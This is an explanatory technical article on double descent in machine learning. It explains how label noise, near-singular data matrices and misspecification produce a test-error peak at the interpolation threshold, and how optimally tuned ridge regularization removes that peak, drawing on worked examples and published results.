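# Label noise and regularization in double descent

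## Why does test error peak when a model can just fit its data?

In double descent, a machine-learning model's error on new data first falls as the model grows, then climbs to a peak at about the size where the model can just fit its training data, and then falls again. Statistics textbooks explain the first fall, because small models miss real structure in the data, and the climb, because larger ones start to fit chance patterns, but they give no reason to expect the second fall.

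A model trains on examples that each pair an input with a label. Its training error is its average error on those examples, and its test error is its average error on new examples from the same source. A model with enough adjustable parameters can reach zero training error by reproducing every training label, including the mistaken ones. The interpolation threshold is the point at which a model is just able to do this, and the interpolation peak is the maximum test error near that point.

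The name "double descent" comes from *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2018). The paper showed the pattern in small neural networks, in ensembles of decision trees and in models that learn only how to weight a fixed set of random features. One of these random-feature models was trained on 10,000 images of handwritten digits. It did worst with 10,000 features, when it could not classify digits at all, and with many more features it did better than every smaller version. The peak had been known for decades. Loog, Viering and colleagues (2020), in *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent*, trace it to experiments by Vallet and colleagues in 1989, a theoretical result by Opper and colleagues in 1990, and curves that Duin plotted from real data in 2000.

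Training time and sample size, like model size, can move a model across the threshold. In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) found that the test error of a single large network can fall, rise and fall again during training, peaking at about the time training error nears zero. A larger training set is harder to fit exactly, so extra data can make a model's predictions worse by moving it from well past the threshold to the threshold itself. The same team described all three cases with one quantity, the largest number of samples on which a training procedure reaches nearly zero training error. They expect test error to peak when that number is close to the number of samples used.

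In experiments, the strongest peaks appeared when the training data contained label noise, meaning random error in the labels. Label noise puts some examples in the wrong class in classification and adds random amounts to the numerical labels in regression. The standard defence against fitting these errors is regularization. Its simplest form is ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty of strength lambda on the sum of squared weights. A well-chosen lambda can remove the peak, but the cause of the peak is easiest to see without a penalty.

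### Dividing noise by singular values

Linear regression shows the cause completely, because its average error has an exact formula. Take n training samples. Each input x consists of d independent standard Gaussian numbers (mean zero, variance one), and each label is a weighted sum of them plus noise:

y = b·x + e

Here b holds the true weights and e is a random number with mean zero and variance s². Least squares picks the weights that minimize the sum of squared training errors. Even the true weights would have an average squared error of s² on noisy test labels, and this error is the noise floor. The excess risk is any error above the noise floor. For inputs of this kind, it equals the average squared distance between the fitted weights and b.

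Now stack the inputs as the rows of a data matrix X, with n rows and d columns. The singular value decomposition, a standard tool of linear algebra, breaks X into perpendicular directions and gives each direction i a singular value γᵢ, which measures how much the training inputs vary along it. To find the weight along direction i, least squares takes the matching component of the labels and divides it by γᵢ. The true signal entered the labels multiplied by γᵢ, so the division restores it. The noise entered without that factor, so it lands in the weights as eᵢ/γᵢ, where eᵢ is the component of the noise that belongs to direction i. Averaged over the noise, the damage to the weights is

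s² × (1/γ₁² + 1/γ₂² + …)

with one term for each nonzero singular value. A singular value of 20 shrinks the noise to a twentieth. A singular value of 0.1 makes it ten times larger, and one such direction can ruin the whole fit.

Singular values that small are rare unless n is close to d. *The smallest singular value of a random rectangular matrix* (2008) proves that, for a matrix of independent random entries with n rows and d columns, the smallest singular value is very likely at least of order √n − √(d−1). That expression is about 9 for 1,000 samples and 500 inputs, but falls to about 0.02 when there are 500 of each.

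Suppose there are 490 samples in 500 dimensions. Any 489 of them span all but 11 dimensions, so the part of the remaining sample that lies outside their span has an average squared length of only 11, compared with 500 for the whole sample. To fit the noise in that sample's label without changing the other 489 fits, the weights have to move a long way along this part because it is so short. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (Nakkiran, 2019) shows the same effect with a toy data set of d − 1 perpendicular samples, each of length d. Adding one ordinary Gaussian sample reduces the smallest nonzero singular value from d to something of order 1.

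ICLR Blogposts' *Double Descent Demystified* reports that test error also spikes at the threshold in linear regressions on real data, covering California house prices, diabetes and life expectancy. Setting the small singular values to zero before fitting shrank or removed the spike.

### The exact risk

The leftover pieces also give a formula for the noise's contribution to the excess risk. For n below d, the sum of 1/γᵢ² equals the sum, over all samples, of one divided by the squared length of the sample's leftover piece. That squared length follows a chi-squared distribution with d − n + 1 degrees of freedom, and the average of its reciprocal is 1/(d − n − 1). There are n samples, so the noise contributes s² n/(d − n − 1). For n above d, swapping the roles of rows and columns gives s² d/(n − d − 1).

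Below the threshold there is a second loss. With fewer samples than dimensions, the data carry no information about the part of b that lies outside the span of the samples, and the fit sets that part to zero. The span is a random n-dimensional slice of a d-dimensional space. On average it captures a fraction n/d of the squared length of b and misses the rest. Putting the pieces together, the excess risk is

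- s² d/(n − d − 1) for n above d + 1
- |b|² (1 − n/d) + s² n/(d − n − 1) for n below d − 1

These formulas come from *Two models of double descent for weak features* (Belkin, Hsu and Xu, 2019), for the case where the model uses all the relevant inputs, with the noise floor subtracted. They hold for any finite n and d in their ranges. At the three sample sizes in between (d − 1, d and d + 1), a single training set still gives a finite error, but nearly singular data matrices occur often enough that the average over training sets is infinite whenever there is noise.

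The inputs need not be Gaussian. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) proves that other distributions of independent inputs lead to the same curve when n and d grow in a fixed proportion, provided the inputs have equal variance and their extreme values are not too frequent. The limiting curve is now a common reference point, and *Shaping double descent in quantum extreme learning through model design* (Meyer, Yilmaz and colleagues, 2026) calls it the canonical double descent curve.

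### Why extra dimensions help again

At n = d, exactly one set of weights fits the training data, and it has to fit the noise even if that requires very large weights. Once d exceeds n, infinitely many sets of weights fit the data exactly. Hastie and colleagues show that gradient descent starting from zero weights, the usual way to train such a model, converges to the fit with the smallest sum of squared weights, called the minimum-norm fit. Ridge regression approaches the same fit as lambda shrinks to zero.

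A single training sample shows why a small norm limits the effect of noise. Suppose its label is off by e. The smallest correction spreads the error over all d weights in proportion to the inputs, and its squared length is e² divided by the squared length of the input, or roughly e²/d. Doubling the number of dimensions therefore roughly halves that squared length. The model still reproduces the noisy label exactly, but it does so with many small adjustments, where a model at the threshold would need a few enormous ones. Hastie and colleagues explain the second descent in the same way, noting that the weights can be smaller when the fit is spread over more columns. Belkin and colleagues measured the effect in a model with random features fitted to ten data points. The norm of the weights, after scaling for the number of features, was about 695 with 40 features and about 159 with 4,000.

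How much small weights help depends on what functions they produce in a given problem. In a blog post also titled *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues fitted polynomials to noisy samples of a cubic curve. A polynomial of just high enough degree to pass through every point approximated the true curve very badly, while one of degree 1,000 passed through the same points and stayed close to the curve. A reader pointed out that this result depended on how they had scaled the polynomial terms, which implicitly favoured low degrees. With another scaling, the high-degree polynomial also overfitted, but it was still fairly smooth, with narrow spikes at the data points, and much better than the fit at the threshold.

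In the Gaussian model, adding dimensions without adding samples also means that the data capture less of b, so the term |b|² (1 − n/d) grows while the noise term shrinks. With 500 samples, |b| = 1 and s² = 0.25, the excess risk is 1.43 at d = 600 and falls to 0.75 at d = 1,000, then rises towards 1, which is the excess risk of always predicting zero. At d = 100 it is only 0.06. (Each value of d is a separate problem, with the same total signal spread over more inputs.) The Gaussian model therefore reproduces the peak and the second descent but doesn't explain why very large models often beat small ones. Explaining that requires inputs with more structure. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019) proved in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* that a minimum-norm fit to noisy data can come close to the best possible accuracy only if the directions that are unimportant for prediction far outnumber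 the samples.

### A worked example

Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, use a setting with d = 500, |b| = 1 and noise variance 0.25. Without a penalty, the formulas give these values as the number of samples grows:

| Samples n | Signal missed | Noise absorbed into the weights | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.80 | 0.06 | 0.86 |
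| 250 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 400 | 0.20 | 1.01 | 1.21 |
| 490 | 0.02 | 13.61 | 13.63 |
| 510 | 0 | 13.89 | 13.89 |
| 600 | 0 | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In every row, the test error is the excess risk plus the noise floor of 0.25. More data helps at first because the samples reveal more of b, and below the threshold the excess risk is lowest at about 250 samples. From there to the threshold, each new sample adds more error from noise than it removes from missing signal. From 375 to 625 samples, the fitted model is worse than one that always predicts zero. The excess risk does not drop below its value at 250 samples until there are 668. At n = 490, the data miss only 2 percent of the signal, but the fit is useless because the small singular values multiply the noise variance of 0.25 by about 54.

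If the noise variance is zero and everything else stays the same, the noise column disappears and the excess risk is just the signal the model misses. That risk is 0.50 at 250 samples, 0.02 at 490, and zero from 500 onwards, falling in a straight line with no peak. The data matrix is as close to singular as before, but its small singular values have no noise to magnify. *Double Descent Demystified* describes the corresponding test on real data, which replaced every label with the prediction of the best linear model for the full data set. The labels were then an exact linear function of the inputs, and the spike at the threshold vanished.

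When the linear model is correct, label noise causes the whole peak. If the model is incorrect, error can peak even without label noise. *Double Descent* (Trefethen, 2026) reports a peak error above ten million from fitting polynomials to noise-free samples of a smooth function that is not a polynomial.

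## Does the peak disappear when the labels are clean?

Sometimes it does. In linear regression with a correct model, label noise causes the whole peak, so accurate labels remove it. Without added label noise, some neural networks still show a peak near the interpolation threshold, while others show only a flat stretch or nothing unusual.

### Adding wrong labels on purpose

In the best-known experiments, from 2019, Nakkiran and colleagues trained image classifiers of many sizes on partly mislabelled data. Their main data set was CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training photographs in ten classes. They used ResNet18, a standard 18-layer design, and varied its size by making every layer narrower or wider. Each network trained for 4,000 epochs (passes through the data) with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, and without weight decay or any other explicit penalty.

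Before training, the team gave between 0 and 20 percent of the images a random wrong class. They drew the wrong classes only once, so a cat labelled as a truck kept that label in every epoch, and a large enough network could memorize it. They scored the networks against correct test labels.

With no added noise, test error levelled off around the interpolation threshold. As noise increased, this plateau became a peak that grew and moved towards wider networks. The peak moves because wrong labels follow no pattern, so a network needs more capacity to fit them and the threshold shifts. Nakkiran and colleagues point out that some textbook measures of model complexity therefore cannot predict where the peak will be. Rademacher complexity, for example, measures how well a family of models can fit random labels. It does not depend on the actual labels, so it stays the same when added label errors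 move the peak.

The same paper also reports peaks without added label noise. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, both ResNet18s and simpler five-layer convolutional networks showed a peak. Stopping each ResNet18 at its best epoch did not remove it. Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, also showed a peak when trained to translate German into English or English into French. On CIFAR-10, five-layer networks showed a peak when trained with Adam but not with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD).

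### Errors that were already there

A data set with no added label noise can still contain some. CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, both include some mislabelled images. In translation, the labels are uncertain even if nobody has made a mistake, because a German sentence has several good English versions and the training data usually contain only one.

Gu, Zheng and Aste (2023), in *Unraveling the Enigma of Double Descent*, suggested that such existing errors explain some of the peaks on supposedly clean data. They repeated the earlier experiments with 0, 10 and 20 percent of the labels replaced by a random class. (A random class is sometimes the right one, so replacing 20 percent makes about 18 percent wrong.) On 4,000 MNIST digits with no added noise, the test error of two-layer networks fell steadily as they grew, with only a bend in the curve at the interpolation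 threshold. Adding noise produced a peak. On CIFAR-10, five-layer networks and ResNet18s had a peak even without added noise, and adding it raised the five-layer networks' peak. They think the datasets may differ because a larger share of CIFAR-10's labels are wrong.

| Data, no added noise | Network and training | Test error near the threshold | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Two-layer, SGD, 4,000 epochs | No peak | Gu and colleagues |
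| CIFAR-10 | Five-layer, SGD, 200 epochs | Peak | Gu and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet18, SGD, 200 epochs | Peak | Gu and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | Five-layer, SGD, 500,000 steps | No peak | Nakkiran and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | Five-layer, Adam, 4,000 epochs | Peak | Nakkiran and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet18, Adam, 4,000 epochs | Plateau | Nakkiran and colleagues |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet18, Adam, 4,000 epochs | Peak | Nakkiran and colleagues |
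| Translation | Transformer, Adam, 80,000 steps | Peak | Nakkiran and colleagues |

The CIFAR-10 rows are a problem for this explanation. All the networks trained on the same images with the same existing label errors, yet only some curves have a peak, so the training method must matter too. One difference is the length of training, since 500,000 steps amount to about 1,280 epochs, over six times as many as Gu and colleagues used. The comparison between MNIST and CIFAR-10 is also weak evidence, because the images, the networks and the number of examples differ along with the error rate. A direct test would be to correct the wrong labels in CIFAR-10 and train again, which Gu and colleagues did not do. In a later thesis, *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent*, Gu (2024) put more weight on how hard the task is for the model and speculated that easy tasks may show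 no peak.

Peaks over training time seem to depend more on label noise than peaks over model size do. When Nakkiran and colleagues looked for them in settings without added noise, including CIFAR-100 and translation, they found none, although those settings did have a peak over model size. Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Two Speeds of Learning* by removing the noise. Their network's test accuracy rose, fell and recovered during training with label noise, but the fall disappeared without it. They also fitted a new linear classifier to the network's last hidden layer, and on clean labels it did better than the network's own output layer. The hidden layer therefore still held useful information that the network was not using well. This was a single example, but it fits the earlier results.

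### Why accurate labels can act like noise

Nakkiran and colleagues think double descent is fundamentally about misspecification rather than label noise, and they see added noise as just a convenient way to make a task harder. A model family is misspecified when none of its models can represent the true relation between inputs and labels.

Their argument is a thought experiment about pseudorandom labels. Suppose a secret rule, something like a cipher applied to the pixels, decides which images get a changed label and what the new label is. Anyone who knew the rule could predict the labels as well as before, so the best possible accuracy would stay the same. But if no network in the family can compute the rule, those networks can't distinguish the changed labels from random errors. They would have to memorize each changed label, and the test error should have the same peak as with truly random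 noise.

Linear regression allows an exact version of this argument. In their 2020 paper on optimal regularization, Nakkiran and colleagues start from the same linear problem, with Gaussian inputs and label noise of variance s², but now the input has p dimensions and the true weights are θ. The model uses only d random directions in this p-dimensional space, and a larger model uses more of them.

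For Gaussian inputs, the position along one direction carries no information about the position along a perpendicular one. The part of the label that comes from the other p − d directions is therefore, as far as the model is concerned, a random number with mean zero. On average its variance is (1 − d/p)|θ|², so the model has to deal with a total noise variance of

v = s² + (1 − d/p)|θ|²

This holds even though the unseen part of the label is completely determined by the full input. Belkin and colleagues worked out the exact test error for a model that uses a random selection of d inputs, and the symmetry of the Gaussian distribution makes the result the same for random directions. With n training samples, the expected test error is

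- v × (1 + d/(n − d − 1)) for d below n − 1
- v × (1 + n/(d − n − 1)) + |θ|² (d − n)/p for d above n + 1

The 1 in each bracket accounts for the unseen part of a test label, which the model cannot predict. The fraction next to it accounts for the error added by fitting the unseen part of the training labels, which small singular values magnify exactly as they would label noise. The last term in the second formula comes from signal within the model's d directions that n samples are too few to determine.

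Take p = 1,000, n = 250 and |θ| = 1, with no label noise at all:

| Directions d | Unseen signal in the test label | Unseen signal absorbed into the weights | Signal missed within the d directions | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.95 | 0.24 | 0 | 1.19 |
| 240 | 0.76 | 20.27 | 0 | 21.03 |
| 260 | 0.74 | 20.56 | 0.01 | 21.31 |
| 500 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

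Every label is an exact linear function of the full input, and the error still rises to more than 20 near the threshold. At d = 1,000 the model is correctly specified, so there is no effective noise, and the remaining error comes from having only 250 samples.

Real label noise remains as the model grows. Raising s² from zero to 0.25 increases the test error from 21 to about 28 at d = 240, and from 0.75 to about 1.08 at d = 1,000. The noise raises a peak that already exists with clean labels, much as it does for networks on CIFAR-100.

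The example has no first descent. Always predicting zero gives an error of 1, which is better than using 50 random directions, because each direction carries only about a thousandth of the signal. Belkin and colleagues show that the order in which inputs are added matters a great deal. If the model adds the most important inputs first, the best number of inputs is at or below the number of samples. Random directions are a better match for problems with many weak features and no way to tell in advance which are useful.

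Noise-free peaks also occur with non-Gaussian inputs. Belkin and colleagues studied a model that fits exact values of a function built from many waves, using a random selection of those waves. They proved that this model's error also becomes infinite around the threshold. For neural networks, the explanation is still an analogy. Nakkiran and colleagues believe it extends to deep learning and say their experiments are consistent with it, but they have no measure of how much of an image's label a given network cannot capture.

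### Variance from labels and variance from random features

Two networks trained on the same data can make different predictions because they started from different random weights. This is another source of variance, the part of the error that comes from how much a fitted model changes with chance. (Bias is the error that would remain after averaging over many such models.) Nakkiran and colleagues found that a vote among five ResNet18s helped most near the interpolation threshold. But each network had its own random wrong labels as well as its own starting weights, so we can't tell from this experiment which of the two the vote averaged out.

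d'Ascoli, Sagun and Biroli (2020), in *Triple descent and the Two Kinds of Overfitting*, separated them in a model with random features. Each feature takes a random weighted sum of the inputs and passes it through a fixed nonlinear function, and training only sets how much each feature counts. The random features play the role of a neural network's starting weights. The true relation between inputs and labels is linear, with noise added to the labels.

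If the noise is strong and the nonlinear function is close to a straight line, this model can have two peaks as the number of samples grows. With 100 inputs and 1,000 features, the first peak is near 100 samples and the second is near 1,000. The first is the linear regression peak, where the number of samples equals the number of inputs. The second is at the model's own interpolation threshold, where the number of samples equals the number of features. Small neural networks trained on noisy labels also showed both peaks.

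The calculation divides the variance into three parts, due to label noise, the random features and the choice of training inputs. Label noise alone causes the peak where the number of samples equals the input dimension, so that peak disappears when the labels are clean. Label noise and the random features both contribute to the other peak, which remains with clean labels because the random features still add variance.

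Averaging models also helps distinguish the two peaks. d'Ascoli and colleagues averaged ten models with different random features, trained on the same data. This reduced the peak where the number of samples equals the number of features, but hardly affected the other peak. That makes sense, since all ten models had fitted the same wrong labels, and averaging cannot cancel an error they share.

The linear example with 1,000 directions also depends on this kind of chance, since another draw of 240 directions would leave out a different part of the signal and give a different fit. Misspecification and random features therefore partly overlap as explanations, because a limited set of features leaves out some of the signal and the random draw determines which part.

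### Completely random labels

If misspecification were the real cause of the peak and label noise only a stand-in for it, a correctly specified network should have no peak. Cheng and Spiegel (2026), in *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, tested correctly specified networks by replacing all CIFAR-10 training labels with random classes. The best prediction is then a probability of one tenth for every class, whatever the image, and any of their networks would give this prediction if its last layer were set to zero.

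Cheng and Spiegel still found the peak, which they measured with cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the actual label. Giving every label a probability of one tenth scores 2.30. Near the threshold, single networks averaged 8.66 because they had become confident about labels that nobody could predict. So noise can cause a peak in a neural network without any misspecification, as it does in linear regression. The claim by Nakkiran and colleagues needs a correction, because misspecification can cause a peak in place of label noise but is not what makes label noise harmful.

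Cheng and Spiegel attribute much of the peak to relying on one fitted model. They compared single networks with an average over many networks, which they sampled by adding random disturbances during training. The average had no pronounced peak. With all labels random, the average scored about 2.30. This agrees with the earlier work on variance. However, their mathematical result is only an upper bound on the error, and they do not claim that the gap between a single model and an average is the main cause of the peak in every setting.

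They also found a peak on MNIST with no added noise in random forests, which combine many decision trees. This is weaker evidence about clean labels than it seems. At the threshold, the forest was a single tree large enough to fit every training example, and such a tree typically gives one class a probability of 1 and the rest 0. Cheng and Spiegel replaced zero probabilities with a tiny number, so each mistake of this kind had a loss of about 27.6. Adding trees made the probabilities less extreme, which greatly reduced the loss from mistakes. Some of the peak is therefore due to the large cross-entropy penalty for overconfident predictions.

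### Diffusion models

Diffusion models, which generate images, are a less familiar case because they have no human-made labels. During training, the developer adds random noise to an image and the model learns to predict that noise from the noisy image. This is a regression problem with targets that are random by design. Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models*, using random features and networks trained on small photographs of faces.

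Each of n images had m fixed noisy copies, making nm training examples. In the random-feature version, test error peaked when the number of features reached nm, because the model then had just enough freedom to fit every copy. But test error began to rise much earlier, at about n features, regardless of m. Both variance and bias contributed to this early rise. The bias grew because training pushed larger models towards a rule that maps noisy images back to the specific images in the training set, which is wrong for new images. After the peak, the variance fell but the bias stayed high, and the second descent ended above the first minimum.

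Real diffusion models are trained on each image with roughly a thousand or more different noises, so the peak occurs at model sizes far larger than those in use. Double descent is therefore a poor guide to how large a diffusion model should be. This does not change the account of double descent for ordinary regression. With only one noisy copy per image, the random-feature model's error peaks at n features, then falls below its first minimum as more features are added.

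## Can the right amount of regularization remove the peak?

The right amount of regularization can remove the peak in linear regression with independent Gaussian inputs and the same noise variance for every label. Nakkiran and colleagues proved in 2020 that, in this setting, the expected test error of ridge regression with the best penalty never rises as the training set grows, whatever the true weights, the noise variance or the number of inputs. The results for other kinds of data are weaker, and the evidence for neural networks comes from experiments.

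### How the penalty limits noise

Least squares divides the component of the labels along direction i by the singular value γᵢ, while ridge regression multiplies it by γᵢ/(γᵢ² + λ). The two are almost the same when γᵢ² is much larger than λ, but ridge regression sets the weight along that direction close to zero when γᵢ² is much smaller than λ.

The noise along direction i now adds s²γᵢ²/(γᵢ² + λ)² to the excess risk, where least squares would add s²/γᵢ². In exchange, the fit recovers only a fraction γᵢ²/(γᵢ² + λ) of the true weight in that direction. Independent Gaussian inputs favour no direction, so each one holds |b|²/d of the squared length of the true weights on average. Lost signal and noise together give

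excess risk = average of Σ (λ²|b|²/d + s²γᵢ²) / (γᵢ² + λ)²

where the sum runs over all d directions and γᵢ is zero for those that the samples do not reach.

In the running example (500 inputs, |b| = 1, s² = 0.25), a direction with a singular value of 0.1 adds 25 to the excess risk of least squares. Ridge regression with a penalty of 125 shrinks the estimate in that direction almost to zero, so the direction adds only its share of the signal, 0.002.

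To find the best penalty, differentiate each term with respect to λ. The result is

2γᵢ² (λ|b|²/d − s²) / (γᵢ² + λ)³

The bracket is the same for every direction, so a single penalty minimizes all the terms at once:

λ = d s²/|b|²

This is the noise variance divided by the average squared weight. It does not depend on the number of samples, and in the running example it equals 125. At this value, each term of the excess risk simplifies to s²/(γᵢ² + λ).

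### Why more data stops hurting

The simplified term gets smaller as γᵢ gets larger. A new sample adds a row to the data matrix, and by Cauchy's interlacing theorem, an extra row cannot lower any of the ordered singular values. So every term shrinks or stays the same, and averaging over training sets proves the theorem.

The same argument fails for least squares because a new sample can replace a direction's missing signal, |b|²/d, with a much larger noise term, s²/γᵢ².

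| Samples n | Excess risk without a penalty | Excess risk with λ = 125 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| 250 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| 400 | 1.21 | 0.48 |
| 490 | 13.63 | 0.40 |
| 510 | 13.89 | 0.38 |
| 600 | 1.26 | 0.32 |
| 1,000 | 0.25 | 0.18 |

(Nakkiran and colleagues suspect that the penalized risk has no simple exact formula. The values here use an approximation for large matrices that is accurate to two decimals at this size.)

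A range of penalties can prevent the peak. Nakkiran and colleagues also proved that any fixed penalty above the best one rules out a peak, and their proof works for any penalty of at least half the best value, which is 62.5 here. Weaker penalties shrink the peak without removing it. With λ = 1, the excess risk at 500 samples is about 2.7, while the average excess risk of least squares is infinite there. With λ = 10, it is 0.72 at 250 samples and 0.84 at 500, so a low hump remains. A very strong penalty also prevents a peak, but only by pushing every prediction towards zero.

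The theorem concerns the average over training sets. An unlucky sample can still make one particular fit worse.

### Larger models

A second theorem in the same paper covers models that use d random directions of a p-dimensional input. The signal outside those directions adds to the noise, giving a total variance of v = s² + (1 − d/p)|θ|². With the best penalty for each d, expected test error never rises as d increases.

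The lemma behind this theorem contains a mistake. It gives the best penalty as p²v/(d|θ|²) and describes it as constant for all d, although the formula plainly varies with d. The derivation also divides the signal among p directions at a step where the model has only d. With that corrected, the best penalty is

λ = p v/|θ|² = p s²/|θ|² + p − d

which falls by one with each added direction. For p = 1,000 and d = 240, the printed formula gives a penalty about four times too strong.

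The theorem still holds after the correction. Adding a direction moves a share |θ|²/p of the signal out of the unseen part. At worst, the model learns none of that share, which leaves the error unchanged. The new direction also lowers the best penalty without lowering any singular value, so the model loses no more signal in its other directions than before.

Ridge regression removes a peak caused by unseen signal as well as one caused by label noise. In the earlier example with 250 samples, 1,000 dimensions and no label noise, the best penalty lowers the test error from 21.03 to 0.95 at d = 240 and from 1.25 to 0.89 at d = 500. At d = 1,000 the best penalty is zero, so the error stays at 0.75.

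### Uneven noise and correlated inputs

The proof relies on the same penalty being right for every direction. Nakkiran and colleagues built a two-input problem where it isn't. In 98 percent of samples, only the first input is active and the label is exactly 1. In the other 2 percent, only the second is active and the label is +20 or −20 at random. A linear model can represent the true relation, but the best penalty is zero for the first weight and infinite for the second.

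With one training sample, the best penalty gives an expected test error just below 8.157. With two samples, the best achievable error is above 8.179. The noise floor accounts for 8 of each figure, so the excess risk grows by about a seventh. A second sample makes the training set more likely to include a noisy label, usually alongside a clean one, and a single penalty then has to be a compromise between the two.

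The simple argument doesn't work for correlated inputs, because the best penalty then changes with the number of samples. Nakkiran and colleagues tested a case with 30 Gaussian inputs, half of which had ten times the variance of the rest. Without a penalty, the error peaked at about 15 samples and again at 30. With the best penalty for each sample size, the error fell steadily. They conjectured that this always happens with Gaussian inputs and noise of constant variance.

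They were able to prove it for a different penalty, which applies to the average squared prediction instead of the squared weights. (The theorem as printed uses the inverse of the inputs' covariance matrix, but the lemma it relies on gives the matrix itself.) Using this penalty requires knowing how the inputs vary together, which can be estimated from unlabelled data.

Patil and Du (2023), in *Generalized equivalences between subsampling and ridge regularization*, proved a version of the conjecture in the limit where the numbers of inputs and samples grow without bound in a fixed proportion. If the signal and noise strengths stay the same, the error of ridge regression with the best penalty never falls as the ratio of inputs to samples rises. The inputs can be correlated and need not be Gaussian, and the labels need not depend on them linearly. But the inputs must be linear combinations of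 independent variables without too many extreme values, and their variances must stay within fixed bounds in every direction.

Their proof shows that, in this limit, ridge regression is equivalent to averaging unpenalized fits to many random subsets of the data, with smaller subsets corresponding to stronger penalties. For any given subset size, the averaged fit improves as the full data set grows. More data also allows larger subsets, so the averaged fit at the best subset size can only improve.

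Simon, Karkada and colleagues (2023), in *More Is Better in Modern Machine Learning*, similarly concluded that neither more samples nor more features can increase the error of a model with random features if the penalty is the best one. They proved this rigorously for a formula that estimates the error, but they call their derivation of the formula nonrigorous. It assumes that certain functions of the data can be replaced by independent Gaussian variables. The estimates closely matched their experiments, including one with 256 images from CIFAR-10.

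Simon and colleagues describe the conjecture as resolved, but the original version covers every finite number of inputs and samples. A result about a limit can't rule out a small rise at some particular size, so the finite version still appears to be open.

### Tuned and fixed penalties in neural networks

Nakkiran and colleagues also tried penalties on image classifiers. The first was a model with random features trained on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images. When the penalty was too weak, the model's error peaked as the number of samples or the number of features grew, but the best penalty removed both peaks.

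They then tried different amounts of weight decay on five-layer convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-100, a setting where the error peaks even without added label noise. The best amount varied with width, and when they used the best one for each width, the error fell almost steadily as the networks grew.

That last detail matters because developers often keep the same penalty while changing the size of a model. Xue, Whitecross and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Investigating the Impact of Model Width and Density on Generalization*, found that keeping it fixed can make the widest networks worse than medium ones. They trained ResNet34s, a deeper relative of ResNet18, on CIFAR-10 with 20 percent label noise. With a penalty of 0.0005, test loss followed the usual double descent. With 0.001, test loss rose again at the largest widths, a rise they call the "final ascent".

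The comparison is between networks of different widths at the same penalty. Xue and colleagues attribute the clearer rise to lower losses at intermediate widths, so the rise is not evidence that doubling the penalty harmed the widest networks.

They also analysed a linear model with random features and far more samples than inputs. In that model, adding features makes a fixed penalty less effective. Once the features far outnumber the inputs, doubling the number of features roughly halves the penalty's effect. The variance due to label noise then rises towards what it would be without a penalty. With enough label noise, the total error rises too.

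These results are consistent with the theorems about tuned penalties. The tuned error at each width is the lowest that any penalty can achieve. A fixed penalty may match it at some widths and do worse at others, so its error can rise with width even while the tuned error falls. Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024), in *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction*, proved a similar result for sample size. For uncorrelated inputs in the large-problem limit, every fixed penalty per sample has some noise level at which more data increases the error. With the best penalty, more data never increases the error, even if the test data come from a different distribution.

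The two sets of neural network experiments don't show whether tuned weight decay would make the widest network the best choice when many labels are wrong. The CIFAR-100 test tuned weight decay for each width but added no wrong labels, while Xue and colleagues added wrong labels but did not tune the penalty separately for each width.

Weight decay may not be the best remedy for label noise. Xue and colleagues found that permanently removing a random fraction of a network's weights before training gave a lower test loss than any weight decay they tried, although the two methods have the same effect in their linear theory.

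### Finding the penalty

Regularization can be hard to tune because the test error may have more than one low point. Yilmaz and Heckel (2022), in *Regularization-wise double descent*, gradually weakened the penalty on networks of fixed size and saw the test error fall, rise and fall again. This happened on CIFAR-10 with 20 percent label noise and on CIFAR-100 with no added noise. A search that stops when the error first rises could therefore miss a better setting.

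The proposed explanation for the pattern comes from linear regression on inputs of different scales. Each input has its own best penalty, and the separate error curves can add up to a curve with two valleys. Giving each input its own penalty removes the rise between them. In a two-layer network, penalizing the second layer more than the first also removed the rise and lowered the minimum error.

Most developers already regularize their models to some extent. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, suggest that this may be why double descent generally does not appear when researchers measure how language models and vision transformers improve with size. They count explicit penalties, early stopping and the implicit effect of stochastic gradient descent as regularization. This is plausible, but they did not test it by removing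 the regularization from such models. Early stopping is also not always enough, since it did not remove the ResNet18s' peak on CIFAR-100. Double descent may also be absent because many large models never come close to fitting their training data exactly, and so never reach the interpolation threshold.

Even in linear regression, the formula for the best penalty contains the noise variance and the length of the true weights, which are unknown in practice. The usual solution is cross-validation, which fits the model with many penalties and compares their errors on held-out data. *Implicit vs. explicit regularization for high-dimensional gradient descent* (2025) gives an estimate of the best penalty that takes less computation and achieves the lowest possible ridge error in the limit of large problems, assuming that the true weights are random. *A Simple Approximation to the Distribution of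 the Ridge Regression Estimator* (2026) adjusts the formula for noise that is uneven or correlated between samples. The result is still one penalty for all directions, so it cannot give the two weights in the counterexample the different penalties they need.

Timmermans and Alvarez (2026), in *Optimal ridge regularization revisited*, give the best penalty for the particular inputs in the training set. It equals the noise variance times a ratio that depends on the penalty itself and on how the true weights line up with the data. If the weights are spread evenly over all directions, the ratio is d/|b|², which gives the earlier formula. Their method estimates the weights and the noise from a preliminary ridge fit, then recalculates the penalty until it stops changing. This takes one extra fit when there are fewer features than samples and two otherwise.

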